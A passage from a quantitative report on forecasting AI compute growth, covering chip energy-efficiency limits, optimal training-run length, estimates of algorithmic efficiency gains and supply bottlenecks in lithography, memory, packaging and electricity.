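None of the lowest achievable values is known precisely. For example, a 4-bit operation might need as few as 30 switches or as many as 3,000. Ho and colleagues drew random values from a range for each quantity and got a geometric mean of 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule.

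To compare this with an H100, which performs about 1.4×10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, they assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. On that assumption, the limit is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. It would be about 800 times if a 16-bit operation needed only 4 times the energy, which is closer to how speed varies with number format on current chips.

Ho and colleagues give even odds that the true limit is higher than their central estimate of 200. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000. A forecaster who wants an upper bound should therefore use about 1,000 or more.

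The estimate excludes three kinds of hardware that could exceed it: analogue chips, chips that compute inside memory, and reversible computers, which recover energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. By Landauer's principle, irreversible computing of any kind releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit erased, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules.

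Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses both limits. It treats the factor of 200 as about two orders of magnitude of improvement left in the current paradigm. For Landauer's limit, it assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, which allows 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so the gap is about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which it rounds to six. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note. Reaching the second limit would require engineers to eliminate almost every other source of energy loss, including the wires, so it is a poor guide to what anyone could build soon.

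Neither limit is likely to matter in a five-year forecast. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement on the H100, which came out in 2022, would take until about 2038. (Epoch AI also gives a slower estimate, a doubling every 2.7 years, which would move the date to about 2043.) Even if the limit were 40 times the H100's efficiency, chips would not reach it until 2033. To improve efficiency 200-fold in five years, chipmakers would have to multiply it by 2.9 every year.

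Electricity costs also limit how much price-performance can improve. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 that cost $30,000 in 2023 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chip were free but used the same amount of power, the total cost would fall from $33,000 to $3,000, and a dollar would buy 11 times as many operations. A larger gain would require better energy efficiency or cheaper electricity.

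### How long a run is worth continuing

In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, meaning the natural logarithm of its annual growth factor, then a run of length L that ends at the deadline gets operations per dollar in proportion to

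L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Past that length, the developer gains more from waiting for better chips than from starting earlier.

With price-performance growing 1.32× a year, g is about 0.28 and the best length for a training run is 3.6 years. Other factors that grow while the developer waits add to g and shorten the best length. Better algorithms add to g because the developer may have to choose a training method at the start, and a rising budget does if the developer has to buy all the chips at once.

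| What improves with waiting | Best length, 2022 inputs |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same, but adding new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

The nine-month limit comes from putting newer numbers into the second row. Epoch AI used growth of 1.35× a year for chips and 3× for algorithms, so g is 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, and L is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months mostly reflects uncertainty about algorithms. The best length is 12 months if algorithms improve 2× a year and less than 6 months if they improve 6× a year.

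Epoch AI left out rising budgets because it thinks developers can add chips during a run. But the last row of the table, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, shows that budgets still matter even then, because chips added later have to use the old training method. With the newer growth rates, and hardware spending growing 1.9× a year as it has for leading supercomputers, their equation gives a run length of about 7 months.

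A training run somewhat longer than the optimum gives only a slightly worse result. If the optimum is 8.6 months, the formula implies that a 12-month run achieves 94% of the best possible result and a 17-month run achieves 74%. Nine months is therefore better understood as the point where longer runs stop helping than as a length developers can't exceed.

### Do developers behave this way?

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, written in 2023 by a student working with Epoch AI, tested the model on 95 past training runs. The longest lasted six months, which was consistent with all but the shortest limit. But developers didn't seem to be making the trade-off in the model. The average run used a chip that was 2.5 years old, which roughly halved its performance per dollar, and longer runs didn't use worse chips than shorter ones.

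The post also objects to two of the assumptions. New chips arrive every year or two, so a delay of a few months often brings no improvement. And developers keep their chips after a run, so buying them just before the deadline isn't as wasteful as the model implies.

The second objection is a reason for shorter runs, so it doesn't weaken the limit as an upper bound. A more serious problem is that developers may be able to change their methods partway through a run. Members of the open-source group EleutherAI told the student that researchers sometimes do this, and that it can make runs longer. If developers could adopt every new method without starting again, better chips would be the only reason to wait, and the best run length would be more than three years.

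In a reply to the post, a member of Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh improving a model further against the drawbacks of releasing it late, but still expected a limit of about a year on training runs to roughly hold. That seems reasonable while algorithms improve quickly, since competition to release models gives developers another reason to stop training.

### Compute growth after runs stop lengthening

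Epoch AI projects that the trend in run length will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, took up to about 90 days to train. A rough calculation from that length, assuming growth of 1.4× a year, also gives 8.6 months in 2027.

If training compute grows 5× a year and longer runs account for 1.4× of that, growth will fall to about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4) once runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimated this more directly by calculating how much compute 19 frontier models would have used if each had trained for one year. That figure grew 3.2× a year (90% interval 2.3× to 4.3×), while actual training compute grew 4.8×.

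Because run length has a limit, an upper bound should include it as a single factor, the longest worthwhile run divided by the current length. On Epoch AI's trend, frontier runs will last about 7.5 months at the end of 2026. Extending them to 8.6 months would add 15% to training compute, and extending them to 14.2 months would add 90%. Extrapolating run-length growth of 1.4× a year for five years would instead multiply compute by 5.4 and imply runs of more than three years.

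Making up for the lost growth with more chips gets harder as runs get larger. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates that in a three-month run with the technology of the time, chips would spend more time moving data than calculating if the run exceeded about 2×10²⁸ FLOP. That is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and growth of 5× a year would reach it in late 2027. Longer runs ease this problem because they need fewer chips at once for the same number of operations.

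## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better training methods and data let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Estimates of this gain range from about 1.6× to 20× a year. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies effective compute by about 10 and the higher by about 3 million, so algorithmic efficiency adds far more uncertainty to a forecast than any other driver.

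### Fixing the performance and counting the compute

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers usually choose a level of performance, find the least compute used to reach it in each year, and fit a log-linear trend. If the natural logarithm of the compute needed falls by b per year, the compute needed halves every ln 2 ÷ b years.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classification network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving roughly every 16 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites the 44-fold figure.

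Progress in language models is harder to track because new models soon get near-perfect scores on any given test. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, fitted a statistical model to data from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the short life of tests by combining 38 of them. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models to the formula

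score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. Each model gets one capability, and each test gets a difficulty and a slope, so models that never took the same test can share a scale. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in methods. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k across the three families was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

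Small errors in k change the estimate greatly because k is in the exponent. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but see no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range is 1× to 50×. The total capability of leading models rose 0.55 units a year, so on the central estimate slightly more than half of the improvement came from better methods and the rest from extra compute.

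Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, collects these and other estimates, including 3× a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and 16× from Aaron Scher.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Halving time | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | 1.7× | – | 16 months | 13× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× | 8 months | 180× |
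| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× | 7.6 months | 240× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.6 months | 7,800× |
| Scher (2025) | 16× | 2× to 200× | 3 months | 1,000,000× |

(Scher's range is an 80% interval around an overall guess of 20×. The 1.5× to 64× comes from a later calculation with updated data.)

The ranges are wide partly because few models have both known training compute and a comparable score. Drawing trend lines through so few points can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out about a month later and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain to a full year gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

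The 2024 study's statistical models assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that they don't, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

Ho's own best guess is that algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, improves 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Several estimation methods and direct comparisons between models provide fairly good evidence for some kind of rapid progress. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From that comparison, Ho calculates a gain of 2× to 5× a year, well below 10×.

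### Gains that grow with scale

By the 2024 study's estimate, language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components improved efficiency by less than 2×. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but all the changes together gave only 7.9×, so multiplying can overstate the combined gain even at a single scale. With published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total came to about 76×.

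Gundlach and colleagues found most of the unexplained efficiency gain by comparing networks of different sizes. As compute increased, error fell faster in Transformers than in LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the previous standard design for language. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3×10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage.

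The switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide compute between model size and training data, contributed a further 3.7×. The other gains counted contributed a combined 2.6×. Multiplied together, all the gains come to about 3,360×, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the logarithm of that total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions might yield only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would deliver in ten years.

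The measured rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. If developers keep training the same kind of Transformer with ever more compute, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it doesn't rise at all relative to an earlier Transformer that scales equally well.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for this kind of scale dependence and judged it negligible. The experiments seem to be better evidence than that test on whether the dependence exists, because compute and date rise together in historical data and a statistical model can easily mistake one for the other. They are weaker evidence of its size. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs might scale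 better.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions into compute-dependent advances, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. It estimates from published results that the Transformer, which it classes as compute-dependent, was worth a 20× to 50× increase in compute. The estimate is about 1.7× each for two compute-independent advances: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order.

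They then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, which makes a model compare each word with only some of the others, made the smaller model less compute-efficient (a gain of 0.52×) and roughly broke even in the larger one (0.96×). This fits its classification as compute-dependent. But three supposedly compute-independent techniques gave a combined gain of 3.5× in the smaller model and only 1.8× in the larger, so their gain wasn't independent of compute either. Two small models can't establish a trend in either direction, but they show the risk in assuming that a gain from a small experiment will hold at full scale.

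### When 2× becomes 20×

Suppose that matching a 10²² FLOP training run that uses a new method would take twice as much compute with the old method, and that matching a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take 20 times as much.

| | Small run | Large run | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000× |
| Gain from the new method | 2× | 20× | 10× |
| Effective compute | 2×10²² FLOP | 2×10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000× |

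A forecaster who applies the gain measured on the small run to the large run gets an effective compute of 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times too low. Applying a leading developer's 20× gain to a small developer gives a figure ten times too high.

The usual calculation also gets growth rates wrong. Nobody improved the method between the two runs, yet effective compute grew ten times as much as training compute, and the calculation would attribute that tenfold difference to better algorithms. If the scale-up took four years, the apparent algorithmic progress would be 1.8× a year, and it would end as soon as compute stopped growing.

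The gain in the example grows about 2.2× for every tenfold increase in compute, which isn't extreme. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.1× a year, which is about the same gain per tenfold increase in compute.

With scale dependence of this strength, training compute growth of 5× a year produces apparent algorithmic progress of 1.7× a year. If compute growth falls to 3.6× a year because training runs stop getting longer, apparent progress falls to 1.5×. A forecaster who lowers compute growth but keeps the algorithmic factor at 1.7× will therefore overestimate effective compute.

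*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. A sudden, large improvement in algorithms would then have a limited effect until developers had accumulated more compute.

### What the headline rate includes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the headline rates combine several kinds of improvement. Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning algorithm itself, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. Better data is a separate source of gains, and includes text written by paid experts and the outputs of better models (training on these is called *distillation*). Engineers also adapt software to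 each new chip and cluster, but those gains are limited because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

Counting engineering that makes better use of chips as algorithmic progress can count the same gain twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and engineers restore it to 60%. This is a real 1.5× improvement, but an outside forecaster who assumes constant utilisation has already included it in the growth of training compute. The same applies when engineers make training work with shorter number formats on a new chip, because the chip's higher peak speed already reflects the shorter formats.

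As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73 to match GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that 6× could come from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from software optimisation and 8× from data. Byrnes chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that the argument is consistent with the price. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9× a year.

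Readers' replies to Byrnes raised several objections:

- One listed techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, many of them from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, and put a single one, the Muon optimiser, at about 2×. A member of Gundlach's team answered that their study covers only the period up to mid-2023. Byrnes had raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5× to 10× after earlier comments.
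- The same reader argued that software optimisation contributes little, because large training runs have achieved between 30% and 55% utilisation ever since 2019. This supports the warning about double counting, since the engineering has mostly kept utilisation from falling.
- Another reader objected to treating training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers as something other than efficiency. A small model trained this way can match a much larger one without it, so it saves compute by the usual definition.

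Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025. Byrnes found this implausible, because 4× a year since 2018 would come to about 16,000×. A reader replied that Amodei meant only the current rate. The reader seems right, because Amodei also wrote that progress had probably sped up a lot since 2020, when Hernandez and Brown's figure implied 1.68× a year.

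Some experimental evidence now supports the role of data in algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge had argued, in a post discussed in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for growth that compute doesn't explain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, combined model designs and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data improved efficiency by 12×, and newer designs improved it by 3.7×.

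Those two factors multiply to 44×, but when Patel and the co-author changed both together, the gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. The gains from data and algorithms therefore overlap, and multiplying them as if they were separate drivers would overstate their combined effect.

The result also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older web text, probably because the questions covered topics common on ordinary web pages. Larger models may gain less from careful filtering, since they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Most of the newer collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, so this source of progress could run out unless developers find or generate more good text.

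### Post-training and the cost of running models

Most of these estimates cover *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. They largely exclude *post-training*, the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions or reason through problems, because developers publish little about how much compute that stage uses. Epoch AI cites a finding that early reasoning models improved on maths and science tests about as much as they would have with 10× more training compute. But these models also write far more text for each answer, so part of the gain comes from using more compute to answer questions, rather than from training. Individual post-training techniques have matched the effect of 5× to 30× more training compute on particular tests, but these figures don't give an annual rate.

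The cost of running a finished model is a separate quantity. Epoch AI puts one year's growth in the world's capacity to run agents at 4.6×, compared with 2.6× for computing power. The 4.6× figure measures hardware, so multiplying it by the growth in compute would count the chips twice.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report that total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, explains how Epoch AI's index works. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once if each has a stored context of 262,000 tokens and adds about 1,000 more. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has 8 times the capacity of the older H200, a much bigger advantage than it has in peak speed. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity to run agents.

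The index leaves out software maturity and the efficiency of particular models. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the calculated capacity. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform, Rubin, should raise capacity per chip only about 2.2×.

Prices have fallen faster still. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the price of answering a question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen 13× a year since 2023 for models that score at least 81.25%. For other milestones, Epoch AI has found falls of 9× to 900× a year. Prices also reflect competition, profit margins and hardware costs, so their fall overstates the gain in efficiency. Another study led by Hans Gundlach estimated a gain of about 3× a year after dividing out the fall in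 hardware prices and using only openly available models to limit the effect of competition.

Byrnes attributes most of that 3× to distillation. One reader countered that distillation should give only a one-time improvement. But each new generation of large models provides better teachers, so a small model of fixed size can keep improving even if the distillation technique stays the same.

### What effective compute can mean

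Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, combine the drivers into a single rate. They take growth of 1.5× a year in computing power per dollar, 2.5× in investment and 3× in algorithmic efficiency:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round 11.25× a year down to 10× and call it conservative, while warning that the uncertainty in each factor compounds. Over ten years, 10× a year gives a factor of 10 billion, about a third of what 11.25× would give.

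Whether 10× a year is conservative depends on whether the forecast covers aggregate compute or only the largest training runs. Genewein and colleagues apply the rate to aggregate effective compute. Their hardware and investment factors imply that compute grows 3.75× a year, but the compute sold worldwide has recently grown 2.5× a year. Combined with their 3× for algorithms, 2.5× gives 7.5× a year, and the growth over ten years is about one-eighteenth of the 10 billion× that 10× a year gives. For the largest training runs, compute growth of 5× a year would give 15×. Using 6× for algorithms instead of 3× would double any of these rates.

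They also attribute the efficiency gains mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which conflicts with what Gundlach and colleagues found. If the gains depend on scale, the algorithmic factor won't stay at 3× when investment slows.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that, with the factor of 10 billion, developers could run more copies of an AI system for each one they can run today than there are people on Earth. That requires efficiency gains in running models, whereas the 3× in the product comes from studies of training. They also cite a similar 3× for running open models, so the calculation can still hold. But it would describe more copies of today's systems and wouldn't show how capable a new system trained with all that compute would be.

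Effective compute is well defined only for a given reference method, performance measure and scale. If the multiple is large enough, nobody in the reference year could have done the equivalent training run, so the estimate depends on extrapolating how the old method would have scaled.

Distillation complicates even this definition. A small model trained on a large model's answers may perform nearly as well with a thirtieth of the large model's compute. But a developer whose largest model used 10²⁵ FLOP can't use distillation to match a 3×10²⁶ FLOP model, because there is no such model to learn from.

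An upper bound on effective compute is also harder to justify than one on training compute, because no budget or power supply directly limits how good algorithms can get. If efficiency has improved 6× a year since 2020, the total gain is already more than four and a half orders of magnitude, and Cotra's draft allowed at most five.

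## Chips, electricity and the share one developer can use

A second family of decompositions starts from physical supply instead of money, because a training run needs chips and a data center with enough electricity to run them. The resulting limits hold however much money developers can raise, at least until someone builds more factories and power lines.

### Starting from energy or from the world's chips

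The simplest identity of this kind is

compute = energy × operations per joule

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adds a factor for the share of society's energy that goes to computing. Data centres of every kind used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, which leaves room for 400-fold growth. This bound is much too loose for the next few years, so forecasters look instead at how much electricity can reach data centres.

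The answer also depends on the assumed efficiency. The paper uses 10¹² operations per joule, which looks optimistic, so a run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP takes 83 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025 held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which works out to 1.1 kilowatts each. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilisation OpenAI would get 3.6×10¹¹ operations per joule, and the same run would take about 230 gigawatt-hours. At that efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre running for a year would perform about 1.1×10²⁸ FLOP, more than 20 times Grok 4's training compute.

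The other identity starts from the chips that exist:

training compute = world compute stock × developer's share × share given to one run × time × utilisation

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, used these factors to project the training runs in AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published by the AI Futures Project. For a run lasting from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean assumed that the world has 18 million H100-equivalents, and that the leading company uses 9% of them and devotes 40% of its share to training. That leaves about 650,000 H100-equivalents for training, which perform 4×10²⁷ FLOP in eight months at 30% utilisation.

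The two shares and utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Only the first factor, the world stock of chips, can keep growing for long. Once the other factors reach their limits, a developer's training compute can grow no faster than that stock.

### The machines that print chips

An AI data centre needs processors, memory, packaging that joins the two, electricity and a building. As with the inputs to a single training run, the scarcest one sets the limit:

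new compute in a year ≤ the smallest of the amounts that lithography, memory, packaging, power and construction allow

Comparing these ceilings requires a common unit, usually gigawatts of data centre capacity.

Lithography is the step that prints a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chip researcher Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, works out how many machines a gigawatt requires:

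- A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, and each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That is 1.1 million passes.
- Memory and other chips bring the total to roughly 2 million passes.
- A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year.

One gigawatt a year therefore occupies about three and a half machines. They cost around $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre, so money is hardly the obstacle. ASML makes about 70 machines a year, and Patel expects only a little over 100 a year by 2030. A small specialised workforce at Carl Zeiss makes the roughly 18 mirrors in each machine, and thousands of other suppliers would have to expand too. Patel says few of them believe demand will grow as much as AI companies say. ASML has since become more worried. In October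 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said current supply plans would not be enough, according to Mint's *AI’s Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check?*.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, turns Patel's estimate into an upper bound. It assumes about 700 machines by 2031 and calculates that they could produce chips for 780–870 GW from 2026 onwards. Patel's figures of 250 to 300 machines at the start of 2026 and annual deliveries rising from 70 to 100 give almost exactly the same range, with deliveries interpolated as 90 for 2028 and 95 for 2029.

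| Year | Machines at start of year | Capacity if all of them made AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 250–300 | 71–86 GW |
| 2027 | 320–370 | 91–106 GW |
| 2028 | 400–450 | 114–129 GW |
| 2029 | 490–540 | 140–154 GW |
| 2030 | 585–635 | 167–181 GW |
| 2031 | 685–735 | 196–210 GW |
| Total | | 780–866 GW |

Phones, computers and other products also need EUV machines, so Europe 2031 halves the total to 390–430 GW. It forecasts 373 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2031, just inside that limit. About 30 GW of this already existed at the start of 2026, which makes the margin slightly wider. The remaining 343 GW would take 39% to 44% of all EUV capacity, or more if operators retire old chips.

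The result depends most on the assumption that AI gets half of EUV passes, and the evidence for it is thin. The energy analytics firm Enverus estimates that AI took 20% to 25% of passes in 2025 and expects only about 30% by 2030. At 30%, the machines in the table would supply 234–260 GW, less than the forecast 373 GW. But AI companies could outbid phone makers and take much more than half. The Europe 2031 page calls the halved figure a conservative upper bound, but the number of machines only supports a bound of the full 780–870 GW. Even that could be too low, because Patel ignored improvements in how many wafers each machine can process.

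A developer could also get around the limit by using chips from older factories that don't need EUV. Patel thinks this might happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but expects it to help less than the chips' peak speeds suggest. Large models run across hundreds of chips, and sending data between chips is much slower than moving it within one, so splitting the work across more, weaker chips wastes time and power.

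Converting a ceiling on power into a ceiling on compute requires an assumption about chip efficiency. Europe 2031's forecast implies 12 times as much power in 2031 as at the start of 2026. If operations per joule improve between 1.26× and 1.4× a year for those six years, compute grows 50-fold to 90-fold, or about 2× a year. The choice of unit also changes China's share of the world's AI compute, which is about 11.5% by power but only 5% in H100-equivalents because its chips are less efficient.

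### Packaging and memory

Lithography may not yet be the tightest limit on chip production. In 2023, AI chips used only about 3% of the output of the two most advanced processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of them. When Dean wrote in April 2025, packaging and high-bandwidth memory were in shorter supply, and suppliers planned to expand both by about 1.6× a year. Dean expected them to beat their plans and reach 2×, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which left about 1.65×. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production to around 1.25× a year, but only after 2027.

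Patel puts the constraints in a similar order but treats them as more urgent. AI chip production could grow quickly at first by taking over capacity from phones and computers, but Patel thinks there is little left to take. Packaging plants, power and data centres are quicker to build than chip factories, so in Patel's view the limit moves down the supply chain and reaches ASML by 2028 or 2029.

The older shortages persist for now. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) named advanced packaging, memory and power equipment as the main bottlenecks. The IEA expects these bottlenecks to last for years and has lowered its outlook for electricity use as a result.

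### Electricity

The IEA expects much less growth than the AI forecasters do. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the IEA counts 120 GW of data centres of all kinds today and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI. AI probably already uses 30 to 60 GW, so the additional 90 GW would bring its total to 120–150 GW in 2030. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast for that year is 300 GW.

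Average power consumption is also lower than capacity. The IEA's projection of 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 equals an average draw of 114 GW, less than half the 240 GW of capacity. A forecaster who multiplies capacity by the hours in a year could overestimate energy, and therefore compute, by a factor of two.

The IEA's projection is a central estimate, so a forecaster shouldn't use it as a bound. Such estimates have been rising quickly. CFA UK's *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast* reports that BloombergNEF now expects 118 GW of data centres in the United States alone in 2030, 52% more than it forecast in December 2025. BloombergNEF takes its upper bound from a separate scenario, which is based on AI chip sales and treats chips as the tighter limit.

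CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, by contrast, treats electricity as a tighter limit than chips. In its most aggressive scenario, AI adds 83.7 GW of demand to the US grid by 2030. It argues that capital markets could finance this and technical progress could overcome chip shortages, but that the electricity would be very hard to supply. The IEA says that demand from planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland exceeds the peak that local grids can support, and new transmission lines can take three to five times as long to complete as the data centres.

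Developers can avoid waiting for the grid by generating power on site. About 180 GW of such projects are planned or under construction in the United States, though gas turbines are also scarce now. Patel's ranking seems more convincing for the late 2020s, because companies short of grid power have several alternatives, albeit expensive ones, whereas EUV machines come from a single supplier. Before then, power could well be the tighter limit in some places.

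The largest single training run faces a tighter power limit than the industry as a whole, because it may need all its electricity in one place. RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) extrapolated the growth of training compute and estimated that one site might need 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. (For all AI data centres, it projected 68 GW by 2027.) A later study by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI estimated that the largest run of 2030 would need 4–16 GW.

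Using 8 GW for 8.6 months at the efficiency estimated for OpenAI yields about 6×10²⁸ FLOP. If efficiency improves 1.26× a year until the end of 2030, the total is about 2×10²⁹. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated limits from power, chips, data and the time that signals take to pass through a model, and judged a run of that same size feasible by 2030. Training compute growing 5× a year from Grok 4 would reach that size in spring 2029.

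### Building time and local opposition

Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built sites. It estimates that their combined capacity rose tenfold in two years, to 17 GW, and expects it to reach about 50 GW when all the sites are complete.

Short building times let forecasters predict near-term growth fairly well, because most sites that will open within a year are already visible in satellite images. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The capacity of the largest site would then double every 10 months, compared with every 7 months since August 2024. Larger sites could still emerge for 2028, but this is unlikely for 2027.

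If Meta used all of Hyperion for an 8.6-month run at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 3.3×10²⁸ FLOP by September 2028, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Growth of 5× a year would require 8.6×10²⁸ FLOP by then. To stay on that trend, a developer would have to spread the run over several sites.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a more gradual limit. Investors who are unsure of the returns prefer to build in steps, and bigger projects take longer to plan and finish. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product.

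If lead times lengthen by a year for each order of magnitude of compute, and developers start projects that grow by r orders of magnitude a year, each year's projects finish 1 + r years after the previous year's. Completed compute then grows by only r ÷ (1 + r) orders of magnitude a year. Growth of 5× a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, would fall to 0.41, or 2.6× a year. This assumes that lead times have been constant until now. If they were already lengthening, the 5× figure includes some of the slowdown.

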